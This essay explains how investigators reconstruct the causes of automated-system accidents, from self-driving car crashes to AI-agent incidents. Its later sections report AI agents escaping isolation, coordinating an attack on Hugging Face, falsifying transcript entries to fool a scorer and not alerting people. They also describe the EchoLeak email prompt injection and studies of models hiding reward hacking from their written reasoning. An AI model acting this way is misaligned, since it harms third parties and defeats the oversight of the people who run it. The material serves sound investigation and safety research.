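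Elish (2019) warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame when the system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology and its designers. The operator is the nearest and most visible person, even if they had little control over what happened.

One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus had known about the icing problem and had started replacing the sensors. Within days of the Tempe crash, the city's police chief told a newspaper that Uber would probably not be at fault and the operator might face charges.

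Elish wrote before the final NTSB report, when it was less clear whether the operator had been watching her phone or the program's tablet. The later evidence strengthens the case for holding the operator accountable. She had completed at least three weeks of training, her employer prohibited phone use, and Arizona law prohibits drivers from watching videos. Staying alert is hard for anyone when nothing happens, but she chose to play a television show throughout the drive. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since a machine cannot answer to society in the same way. Operators may also watch more carefully if they know that neglecting the job has consequences.

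A fair test of whether an operator deserves blame is whether a competent person doing the job as instructed would probably have prevented the harm. By this test, the operator in Tempe deserved some of the blame. The driver of the braking car had half a second to react, which is too little time to expect a competent driver to prevent the harm, so blaming that driver would be exactly what Elish describes.

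But the operator's guilt does not make Uber less responsible. The company chose to rely on one person to watch a program that seldom needed intervention, and it rarely checked whether she was watching. Elish's argument is most convincing here because the criminal case ended with a penalty for the operator but none for the people who made those decisions.

Investigators can work better if they leave punishment to someone else. The NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. This gives witnesses somewhat less reason to hide their mistakes. Witnesses can still be prosecuted, though, so an investigator should check their statements against records the witnesses do not control, as the NTSB did with the tablet's log.

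## Asking what the program would have done in other circumstances

An investigator can often find out what a program would have done in other circumstances by running a working copy on the recorded inputs with some of them changed, whereas people who took part in an accident can only guess what they would have done. The results of these counterfactual tests can distinguish between explanations that fit the recorded facts equally well.

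### One crash, three explanations

Suppose a self-driving car enters a junction without the right of way and hits another car, which was signalling a right turn but drove straight on. Judson and colleagues point out that three different programs could have caused this crash. A standard program drives carefully, and would have entered because the turn signal made entering look safe. An impatient program would have entered whatever the risk. A pathological program causes crashes when it can do so without flagrantly breaking traffic laws, as someone planning insurance fraud might want.

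All three programs could leave the same trace. Asking for a reason might not help either, because the standard and pathological programs could both give the reason that driving straight on would probably not cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal.

The law usually punishes deliberate harm more severely than unintended harm. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes observed that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". Judson and colleagues ask only whether a program acts as it would if it had a certain purpose, without claiming that programs have intentions. They note that courts also have to infer a person's intention from the facts.

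Two questions about other circumstances are enough to separate the programs.

| Program | Could a different turn signal have kept the car waiting? | If it had arrived first, and the other car was not signalling a turn, would it have waited? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Pathological | No | Yes |

A car that arrives first has no good reason to wait, so waiting suggests that the program is baiting the other driver into crossing in front of it.

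### How soid gets its answers

Judson and colleagues built a tool called soid to answer such questions with proofs instead of trial runs. An investigator uses it in a loop:

1. Find the critical moment in the trace, and copy the program's inputs and internal state.
2. Describe the circumstances to ask about, by keeping some of those values as logged and letting others vary within limits.
3. Turn everything the program could do in those circumstances into a logical formula.
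4. Use a solver to answer a question about the program's decision.
5. Add the answer to the established facts, and use it to choose the next question.

In the braking car example, the car is travelling at 15 m/s and brakes after two consecutive readings below 26.25 m. An obstacle is 25 m ahead. The previous reading was short, so the count of short readings stands at 1, but the current reading is 28 m, so the car does not brake. The logged state is d = 28 and c = 1, where d is the current reading and c is the count.

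An ordinary run would take those two numbers and follow one path through the code. Symbolic execution instead keeps d and c as symbols. At each "if", it follows every branch the allowed values make possible and records the condition for taking each one. This program has three paths.

| Condition | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| d ≥ 26.25 | Do not brake |
| d < 26.25 and c = 0 | Do not brake |
| d < 26.25 and c = 1 | Brake |

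The three rows, joined with OR, make a formula, Π, that describes the program's decision for every allowed input. A solver either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. The solver in soid, Z3, works on numbers as the computer stores them, so its answers account for rounding.

Each query combines the formula Π with two others, φ for the circumstances and β for the decision in question. Counterfactual queries also exclude F, the state in the log, so that the answer cannot rest on what actually happened. In the table, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies".

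| Query | Formula | The answer is yes if the formula is true for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the program decide β? | (φ ∧ Π) → β | All values |
| Might it have decided β? | φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π ∧ β | At least one set of values |
| Would it have decided β? | (φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π) → β | All values |

(Judson and colleagues write the "might" formula in a longer form that means the same.)

An investigation of the braking car could go like this:

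- Did the program decide not to brake, with d = 28 and c = 1? Yes. This rules out the possibility that it commanded braking and the brakes failed to respond.
- Might it have braked on some other reading between 20 m and 30 m, with c = 1? Yes, and the solver supplies an example, such as d = 22.
- Would it have braked on every reading within 1 m of the true distance, with c = 1? Yes, so the sensor's error made a difference.
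- Would it have braked on all those readings whatever the count? No, and the solver supplies a counterexample, such as d = 25 and c = 0.

The last answer shows that an accurate reading was not enough by itself; the program also needed the short reading before it. The investigator uses the counterexample to choose what to look at next, and decides when to stop.

A "would" query can mislead if the circumstances are impossible. If an investigator mistakenly asks about readings that are both below 20 m and above 30 m, no values satisfy φ, so the formula is true whatever β is. The solver will return "yes" both for whether the car would have braked and for whether it would not have. A "might" query about the same circumstances reveals the mistake, because the answer is "no" for both decisions.

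No method can answer questions like these for every program, but soid's analysis always ends because the investigator limits both the circumstances and the time the program has to decide. The tool leaves everything before the critical moment unchanged and keeps the surroundings fixed afterwards. It can therefore show what the program would have decided, but not whether the crash would have happened.

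### What soid found in a simulated crash

To test the tool, Judson and colleagues trained three versions of a car to drive through a junction in a simulator. All three ran the same code around the learned part, but training rewarded them differently. The standard car lost points for crashing and gained them for speed, the impatient car gained points only for speed, and the pathological car gained points for crashing. Each entered the junction and crashed in the same way. The tool could use only the code and the logs, not the simulator.

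| Query | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Paths | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the car decide to move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | About 4 s |
| With any turn signal, might it have stayed? | Yes | No | No | 3 | About 8 s |
| With any turn signal and a range of positions for the other car, might it have stayed? | Yes | No | Yes | 19 | 139 to 280 s |

The answers distinguish the three cars. But the last query doesn't fully test for baiting, because it moves the other car without specifying which car arrived first. It shows that the pathological car sometimes stays where the impatient one never does. An investigator who wanted to accuse its maker of designing it to bait other drivers would have to specify the order of arrival too.

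The researchers also knew what to look for because they had trained the cars themselves. The tool can only prove answers to questions it is given, so a real investigator would have to suspect baiting before thinking of a question that could reveal it.

Queries about ranges take longer because the program can take more paths, and symbolic execution accounted for most of the extra time. Testing one value at a time would take far longer, because the range in this query contains about 2 × 10¹⁵ different numbers if the program stores the position in the usual 64-bit format. Irrelevant detail added less time. Including a third car outside the junction doubled the time for the turn-signal query to about 17 seconds, without adding any paths.

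In *soid*, their 2024 paper on the tool, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues also describe an interface for people who can't write logical formulas. The investigator picks the critical moment with a slider, changes the other cars through menus, and asks whether the car might or would have moved. The interface could make the method usable in court, but they don't report testing it with lawyers.

The same kind of questioning can divide responsibility between two programs. In another of the team's examples, a truck hides a pedestrian from a self-driving car, and a program monitoring the junction warns the car about a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. The car then detects the pedestrian itself, but too late to avoid a crash. If the car braked on the warning but would have braked harder for a pedestrian, the mistake made a difference. If it ignored the warning and would have ignored a correct one too,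 the mistake probably changed nothing.

### An error outside the model

The team's other case study is the medical program that puts a patient in the wrong risk class. The program uses a decision tree, trained on real patient data, to estimate health risk partly from body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. It does the division correctly, but it receives the weight in pounds and the height in inches, and nothing converts them. The result is about 703 times too small, so a high-risk patient is classified as low-risk.

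The patient's logged weight was 249.973. The investigator first asked whether the program had classified this patient as low-risk, and soid confirmed it in 0.8 seconds. The investigator then asked whether any other weight might have led to a high-risk result, and soid found in about 4 seconds that one could have, with two possible paths.

Judson and colleagues conclude that the missing conversion contributed to the error, but strictly, the two answers show only that the weight made a difference. An investigator could learn more from the solver's example. Suppose the tree's cut-off is an index of 30 and the patient is 70 inches tall. The weight would then have to be at least 30 × 70² = 147,000 to reach the cut-off. An investigator who saw that figure would soon suspect the units, and could check by asking whether the program would have returned "high risk" if the same patient's measurements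 had been in kilograms and metres.

### What the answers depend on

Judson and colleagues argue that a program is in one sense a better source of evidence than a human witness, who can lie. But the program's maker can supply the wrong code or a false log, and investigators learn nothing about the accident from a proof about the wrong program. The method therefore depends on the archived versions and tamper-evident logs described earlier. It also assumes that the program always makes the same decision given the same input and internal state.

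Like any analysis of a trace, the tool has to start from what the program registered. It can show that the standard car would have waited if it had registered a different turn signal, but it cannot show why the car registered the signal it did. To explain a misread signal, an investigator would have to examine the camera and the software that processes its images.

The most serious limitation is that soid doesn't yet support deep neural networks, so it can't analyse much of the software in current self-driving cars or any large language model. For now, the method best suits programs with a readable rule, such as a separate braking rule that engineers might add to a learned driving program.

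### Running the program again

When a proof isn't possible, an investigator can replay the program on its recorded inputs. Once an unchanged replay reproduces the recorded decisions, the investigator can change one input at a time, though each run covers only one set of values.

The recorded inputs stop being valid soon after the program makes a different decision. Suppose the original car drove on at 15 m/s and the replayed one brakes at 6 m/s². After one second of braking, it should be travelling at 9 m/s and be 3 m further from the obstacle than in the recording. From then on, a simulator has to supply the inputs, including the behaviour of other people, so the answer also depends on the simulator's assumptions.

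Investigators can also use replay to test changes to the code. In the Tempe crash, Uber's program discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. To find out whether she would have survived if it had kept them, an investigator could modify a copy of the program to do so and run it on the recorded data. Because the car barely changed speed until the end, the recording would remain valid until the modified program first braked. The investigator could then use simple arithmetic to work out whether it had braked in time.

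Exact replay is harder with language models. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, write that it requires fixed model weights, fixed random seeds, and requests that run one at a time on an otherwise idle server. Grouping requests changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When a system does not meet these conditions, Du and Chen repeat the run many times and report how much the change lowers the risk of harm, with a confidence interval. They also report how closely the replayed actions matched the recorded ones.

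Suppose a program causes harm in 60 of 100 runs on the recorded input, and in 20 of 100 after one change to that input. The change reduces the risk by 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28 to 52.

Leaving aside sampling error, there is at least a two-thirds chance that the change would have prevented this particular accident. Each run uses a different set of random numbers. Of 100 such sets, 60 lead to harm on the recorded input, and at most 20 of those 60 can still lead to harm on the changed input, so the change prevents harm in at least 40 of the 60. If the recorder saved the random numbers from the accident, a single replay with them on the changed input could show whether the harm would still have occurred.

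### When removing a cause changes nothing

Investigators usually interpret such results with what lawyers call the "but for" test, which counts something as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well for the braking car's collision, where both the long sensor reading and the missing safety margin count as causes.

The test fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the accident. Suppose the sensor reading is frozen at 40 m, so the program never commands braking, and the brake line has also burst. Fixing only one of these faults would not have prevented the crash, so the test counts neither as a cause, although nothing else was wrong with the car.

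The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation that deals with such cases. In the modified version that Du and Chen use, a set of facts X caused a harm Y if:

1. X and Y both happened;
2. with some other facts W held as they actually were, changing X would have prevented Y; and
3. no smaller part of X meets the second condition.

W can be empty. In the example, changing both the sensor and the brakes prevents the crash, but changing only one does not, so the two faults together are the cause and each is part of it. Du and Chen grade each part as 1 divided by the number of facts in X and W combined, which gives the sensor and the brakes ½ each. In the earlier case, the long reading and the missing margin would each get 1, because correcting either would have been enough. The grades do not have to add up to 1, because they are not shares of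 blame.

When a backup would have caused the same harm, holding other facts fixed can change whether an action counts as a cause. Suppose program A sends a warehouse robot a command to move, and the robot injures a worker. If A had not sent the command, program B would have sent the same one a second later. By the "but for" test, A's command was not a cause, since the worker would have been injured anyway. But B never sent a command. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes A's command, nobody is hurt, so A's command counts as a cause.

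Du and Chen tested their method and several others on simulated robot accidents with known causes. When either of two actions would have caused the accident by itself, a method that removed one action at a time identified neither as a cause. Language models asked to name the culprit always named one, even in accidents that had none, although the prompt allowed the answer "none". Du and Chen's own method got every case right, but the correct answers came from the same theory of causation as the method, so the result doesn't show that a court would agree with them.

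The calculation also becomes slow, because each additional candidate cause doubles the time. Du and Chen could handle about eight candidate causes in one second. At that rate, 20 would take more than an hour and 30 about seven weeks, so an investigator has to narrow the list first. Finding the causes does not settle who is to blame. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, they reached a different finding about who was culpable in about 70% of incidents.

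### The child struck in Santa Monica

Companies also use counterfactual claims to defend their programs after an accident. On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of the last of five vehicles queueing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. She reported minor injuries.

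Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the company's car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and braked to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph, so the difference matters if the claim is right.

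Waymo's post does not name the model, but it is probably NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver who is always watching the conflict. According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022), the company built NIEON to leave out the human errors that contribute most often to crashes. It is therefore a stricter standard than an average driver. In simulations, NIEON prevented 62.5% of crashes by braking or swerving.

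However, those simulations began after a conflict had already started. If Waymo used the model in the same way here, it put the human driver in the same place at the same 17 mph and compared only what happened next. A short calculation shows how much depends on that. Suppose both the car and the modelled driver brake at 7 m/s². In metres per second, the speeds of 17, 14 and 6 mph are about 7.6, 6.3 and 2.7. The distances needed to slow down are then

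17 to 6 mph: (7.6² − 2.7²)/(2 × 7) ≈ 3.6 m

17 to 14 mph: (7.6² − 6.3²)/(2 × 7) ≈ 1.3 m

On these assumptions, the car must have started braking about 2.3 m, or 0.3 seconds, earlier than the modelled driver, and Waymo's whole claim depends on that faster reaction. This is plausible for a computer, but small changes in the modelled driver's reaction time would greatly change the result.

Approach speed could have mattered more. A modelled driver travelling at 12 mph when the girl appeared at the same distance would have stopped before reaching her if their reaction time was longer than about a third of a second. (The model's impact speed is fixed at 14 mph, so a longer reaction time implies that she appeared further away.) At 15 mph, the speed limit in the preceding zone, a driver with a one-second reaction time would have hit her at about 8 mph.

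This is the main objection from Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he argues that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route, and so would not have needed to brake in a panic. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he applies the same reasoning to companies that call a crash physically unavoidable.

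Waymo's own research supports Koopman's view that the approach matters. The company's 2022 article reports that in an earlier study its software prevented more than half of potentially avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early. But Koopman's claim still needs evidence, because hindsight bias may lead people to overestimate how many careful drivers would have been going slower than 17 mph.

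The federal regulator, NHTSA, is investigating the same issue. According to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency will examine whether the car exercised appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby, and whether it kept to the posted speed limits. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March.

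According to a news report quoted by Boing Boing, Waymo did not release a specific analysis of the crash. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should share its video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged. To check the claim, an independent investigator would need:

- the name and version of the model, with its reaction time and braking rate;
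- the positions of the car and the girl every tenth of a second, and the moment when a person in the driver's seat could first have seen her;
- a range of impact speeds for plausible reaction times, instead of the single figure of 14 mph;
- a second simulation that starts before the car reaches the queue, so that the modelled driver can choose a speed.

For the last of these, the investigator would need to know how people drive there. A school surveillance camera recorded the crash, and if the school has kept footage from other mornings, it would show how fast human drivers pass a similar queue at drop-off. If most careful drivers slow to 12 mph, Waymo compared its car with the wrong driver. If they pass at 17 mph or more, the comparison is fairer, although the car might still have been going too fast.

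Waymo could also run counterfactual queries on its own program. The car was travelling 8 mph below the limit, which may have been a precaution, or the car may still have been accelerating after recently turning a corner. Waymo could replay the approach in simulation without the school, the children and the crossing guard, but with the queue of vehicles still in place. If the simulated car still drove past at 17 mph, the real car's speed that morning was not a response to the school.

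## Investigating agents built on language models

Replaying a program on its recorded inputs works best when the program makes the same decision every time, and agents built on language models often don't. Suppose an agent makes 400 decisions during a task and would repeat each one in 99% of reruns. The chance that a rerun from the start repeats all 400 is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. An investigator therefore usually has to restart the agent many times from a point saved just before the decision in question.

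Finding that decision can be hard too. A transcript can contain more text than a shelf of books, and when agents work together, one agent's action may depend on a message in another's transcript. Unlike a braking program, an agent usually writes out its reasoning, but the reason it writes down isn't always the one that led to its decision. If an agent tends to cheat on tests, the cause may lie in its training, in which case reading the code won't reveal it.

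### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors are the same every time anyone uses the agent. They include its training, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the code that connects the model to users and tools (the scaffolding). Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a misleading web page.

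Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task, and they come last in the chain of causes. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. A coding agent asked to add payments to a website might overlook code that already does part of the job (observation) or not realise that a subscription needs repeated billing (understanding). It might also build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making) or leave out the error handling (execution). These labels describe behaviour and don't assume that the agent thinks as a person does.

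System factors range from easy to very hard to trace. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising a South African political topic in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in the system prompt, which anyone with access could read. A month earlier, an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI could only suggest that several training changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause the problem.

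The paper applies the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would then reveal the recipient's confidential data without any action by the recipient.

| Kind of factor | Possible factor in EchoLeak | Records that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | The scaffolding did not filter out the instructions or stop the data from leaving | Scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs |
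| Contextual | Copilot could read an email from an attacker | The email, and a list of the tools and data Copilot could use |
| Cognitive | Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway | Written reasoning, outputs, and access to the same version for reruns |

Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public information doesn't show which cognitive error occurred. The difference matters because clearer labelling of outside text might correct the first error but not the second. An investigator with the right version of Copilot could test this. If Copilot leaks data in 40 of 100 runs with the original email, but in only 2 of 100 when the email is labelled as coming from a stranger, it had probably confused the two sources. If it still leaks in 38 runs with the label, confusion is unlikely to be the main problem.

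The framework is a good source of hypotheses, but it doesn't rank them, and its categories overlap. It also shows how much an investigation depends on the agent's own account. Of the records the paper lists, only the written reasoning, the outputs and actions, and details such as timestamps directly help investigators identify cognitive errors. Investigators have to get the rest of the evidence by rerunning the agent.

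### The attack on Hugging Face

In a much larger case in July 2026, agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, the agent must use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into using the specified flaw.

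OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice as gaps in the data became clear.

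| Visit | Transcripts available | What the team could establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The main types of message, and how agents reasoned about ethics |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Who wrote most messages, the order of events, and that some transcripts contained false entries |

The researchers found the gaps by testing how complete their data was. On the second visit, they took 100 random messages, of which 15 concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack. It then supplied another set of transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message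 board.

In the final set, the team traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more only to an agent. With one message untraced, the 95% upper bound on the share of messages from agents outside the set is about 4.7%. This narrowly supports the report's claim that agents in the set wrote over 95% of the messages. The set covered only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board because many transcripts had pieces missing.

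The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The team reconstructed them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, and spaced the actions between those moments evenly. To check the method, they hid known times and estimated them from neighbouring known times. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. Errors may be more common than this suggests, because most of the tests fell where known times were close together.

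### AI agents as the investigators' assistants

Many of the 1,300 transcripts were longer than 750,000 words. If that were the average, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all. The team therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free model credits from OpenAI. These agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and picked out passages for the researchers to read.

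Wijk and colleagues call these assistants "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change as routine, and the assistant's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The assistants wrote well over a thousand pages, too many for the researchers to check thoroughly.

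Using GPT-5.6 Sol made this worse, because it had taken part in the attack. The team did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had. A model from another company would at least have been less likely to share its blind spots. Investigators can also plant known examples in the data before the search. If an assistant finds 45 of 50 planted cases of deception, it probably misses about 10% of similar cases, and it could miss a much larger share of subtler ones.

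The assistants' first search for deception missed one of the most important findings, that at least 96 of the transcripts (about 7%) contained false entries about what the agent had done. All the examples the team found were small tests and easy to recognise, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect. The agents' written reasoning suggests that the false entries were aimed at the automated scorer, not people. They would still mislead an investigator in the same way, because both rely on the transcript.

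That makes records outside the agents' reach especially useful. For example, Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access at that time. The match supports the overall timeline, though it can't confirm every entry.

### What the agents were after

The agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task two days before the attack began, within hours of setting up the main message board. This casts doubt on the early explanation that the attack was meant to obtain the answers to their tasks. OpenAI had given that explanation, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* also gave it, before the team's report was published.

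The team concluded that the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer. From reading the paper on ExploitGym, the agents had inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail those that had cheated. They hoped to find details at Hugging Face that would help them get past this check. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the flags they already had would have passed. (Words such as "wanted" and "hoped" are shorthand here for patterns in what the agents wrote and did.)

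An AI assistant classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Most gave several, and these were some of the most common:

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents (of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or transcripts of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
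| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The assistant judged that the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The table alone is weak evidence, because the researchers did not have time to check these labels in detail. The second row also mixes two motives, since an agent might read old transcripts to learn about the scorer. The agents' earlier behaviour is better evidence. They already had the flags and had spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer before they turned to Hugging Face. The team's explanation fits this behaviour much better than a simple theft of answers does, though some agents probably did want solutions.

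Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, so the evidence that they recognised this is more direct. The team found one agent that refused to take part for that reason, and a few that limited what they did. Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did.

In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the investigation found contextual factors, including impossible tasks and a way for agents to communicate. It also found cognitive errors, such as the false belief about the scorer and the decision to continue after recognising that the attack was out of bounds. It revealed little about system factors because how training had produced this behaviour was out of scope. This is a large gap because many agents made the same choice and nearly all of them ran on one model.

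The findings surprised the investigators. Cotra has written that she initially expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately, and assumed that reports of agents leaving notes for each other were garbled or described something minor. She also thought the agents were after the answers. She did not expect them to risk failing their own tasks to help others, or to put so much effort into altering their records. She studies AI risk professionally, and OpenAI had already announced the attack, so she had far more information than anyone making a forecast in June. She wrote her account afterwards, so it may understate what she expected. Investigators could avoid that problem by writing down their expectations before they open the files.

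### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

The conclusions about motive rely heavily on what the agents wrote before they acted. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in which an agent wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat on a programming task by skipping the tests. The same study found that models penalised in training for reasoning about cheating could learn to cheat without writing about it, which is a serious weakness in this kind of evidence.

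Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

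In another experiment, the same researchers trained models that learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. The models did so on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time. An investigator who relied on that reasoning in those five settings would nearly always have missed the cause of the models' answers.

These results are compatible with the openness of the Hugging Face transcripts. A model can follow a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing anything, but it can't easily plan an attack over several days that way. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When a harmful task was hard enough to require written reasoning, the models they tested had great difficulty evading a monitor without substantial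 help. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) also found that longer reasoning generally makes misbehaviour easier to detect.

The Hugging Face agents also seem to have done little to disguise their reasoning. A search of all the transcripts found no agent planning to manipulate its reasoning to fool the scorer, although at least 20% showed clear interest in altering the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning. If so, a company could lose this openness by changing its training, and investigators should ask whether an agent's model was trained on its written reasoning before relying on what the agent wrote.

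Written reasoning is therefore much better evidence that an agent considered something than that it did not. A detailed plan followed by matching actions is strong evidence of purpose, but a transcript that never mentions cheating is weak evidence that a small decision was honest. Stated reasons also need testing, because Mayne and colleagues found that explanations that are informative on average can still mislead in a particular case. Suppose an agent refused a refund and wrote that the receipt was missing. An investigator could add a receipt to the recorded input and rerun the decision 50 times. If the agent still refused in 46 runs, the missing receipt was probably not the main reason.

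### Finding the agent and the step responsible

When several agents fail at a task together, developers want to know which one made the mistake, and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can identify both. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people have marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The responsible step is the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

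The best method correctly identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time, but the step responsible only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Later methods did better by applying the definition more directly. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has the model infer why a step went wrong, propose a correction, and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. On Who&When, it found the right step in 47.5% of failures in automatically generated systems and 29.3% in hand-built ones, compared with 16.7% and 12.1% for the earlier approach. This isn't a real counterfactual test, because the model only predicts the outcome. *AgenTracer* (2025) ran such tests to produce training data, replaying failed runs with corrected steps and inserting faults into successful ones. A small model trained on this data beat much larger commercial models by up to 18%.

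A related benchmark, *TRAIL* (2025), tests how well models find and classify all the errors in 148 long traces. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Newer models may do better on all these tests, but the results suggest using a model to choose where to look first, then rerunning the task with the suspected step corrected.

An event like the Hugging Face attack may have no single step that was responsible for it. One agent set up the main message board, but other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier. Without the first message on the main board, the agents might well have gathered on the other one. As with the frozen sensor and the burst brake line, removing one cause may change nothing because another was enough to produce the same result. An investigator would learn more by identifying a condition that all the agents shared, such as the impossible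 tasks, and running a smaller, properly isolated test without it.

### Who decides what outsiders may investigate

METR published its own proposal for such investigations just before this one began. The table compares the proposal, as The Decoder reports it, with what the team received.

| What METR proposed | What the team had |
| --- | --- |
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had deactivated the main model and said its own researchers could not use it either |
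| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | Nearly complete transcripts for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym had contributed. The team could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. A wider pattern is plausible because METR had already documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions.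 OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned corrections were also out of scope.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers paraphrased the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. According to the report, it removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

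Critics argue that an investigation on these terms is not independent, because OpenAI controlled the scope, the data and part of the text, and could refuse access next time. Some wanted the team to withdraw when it could not examine how the behaviour had begun. Others objected to the team's small size and to the use of a model involved in the attack.

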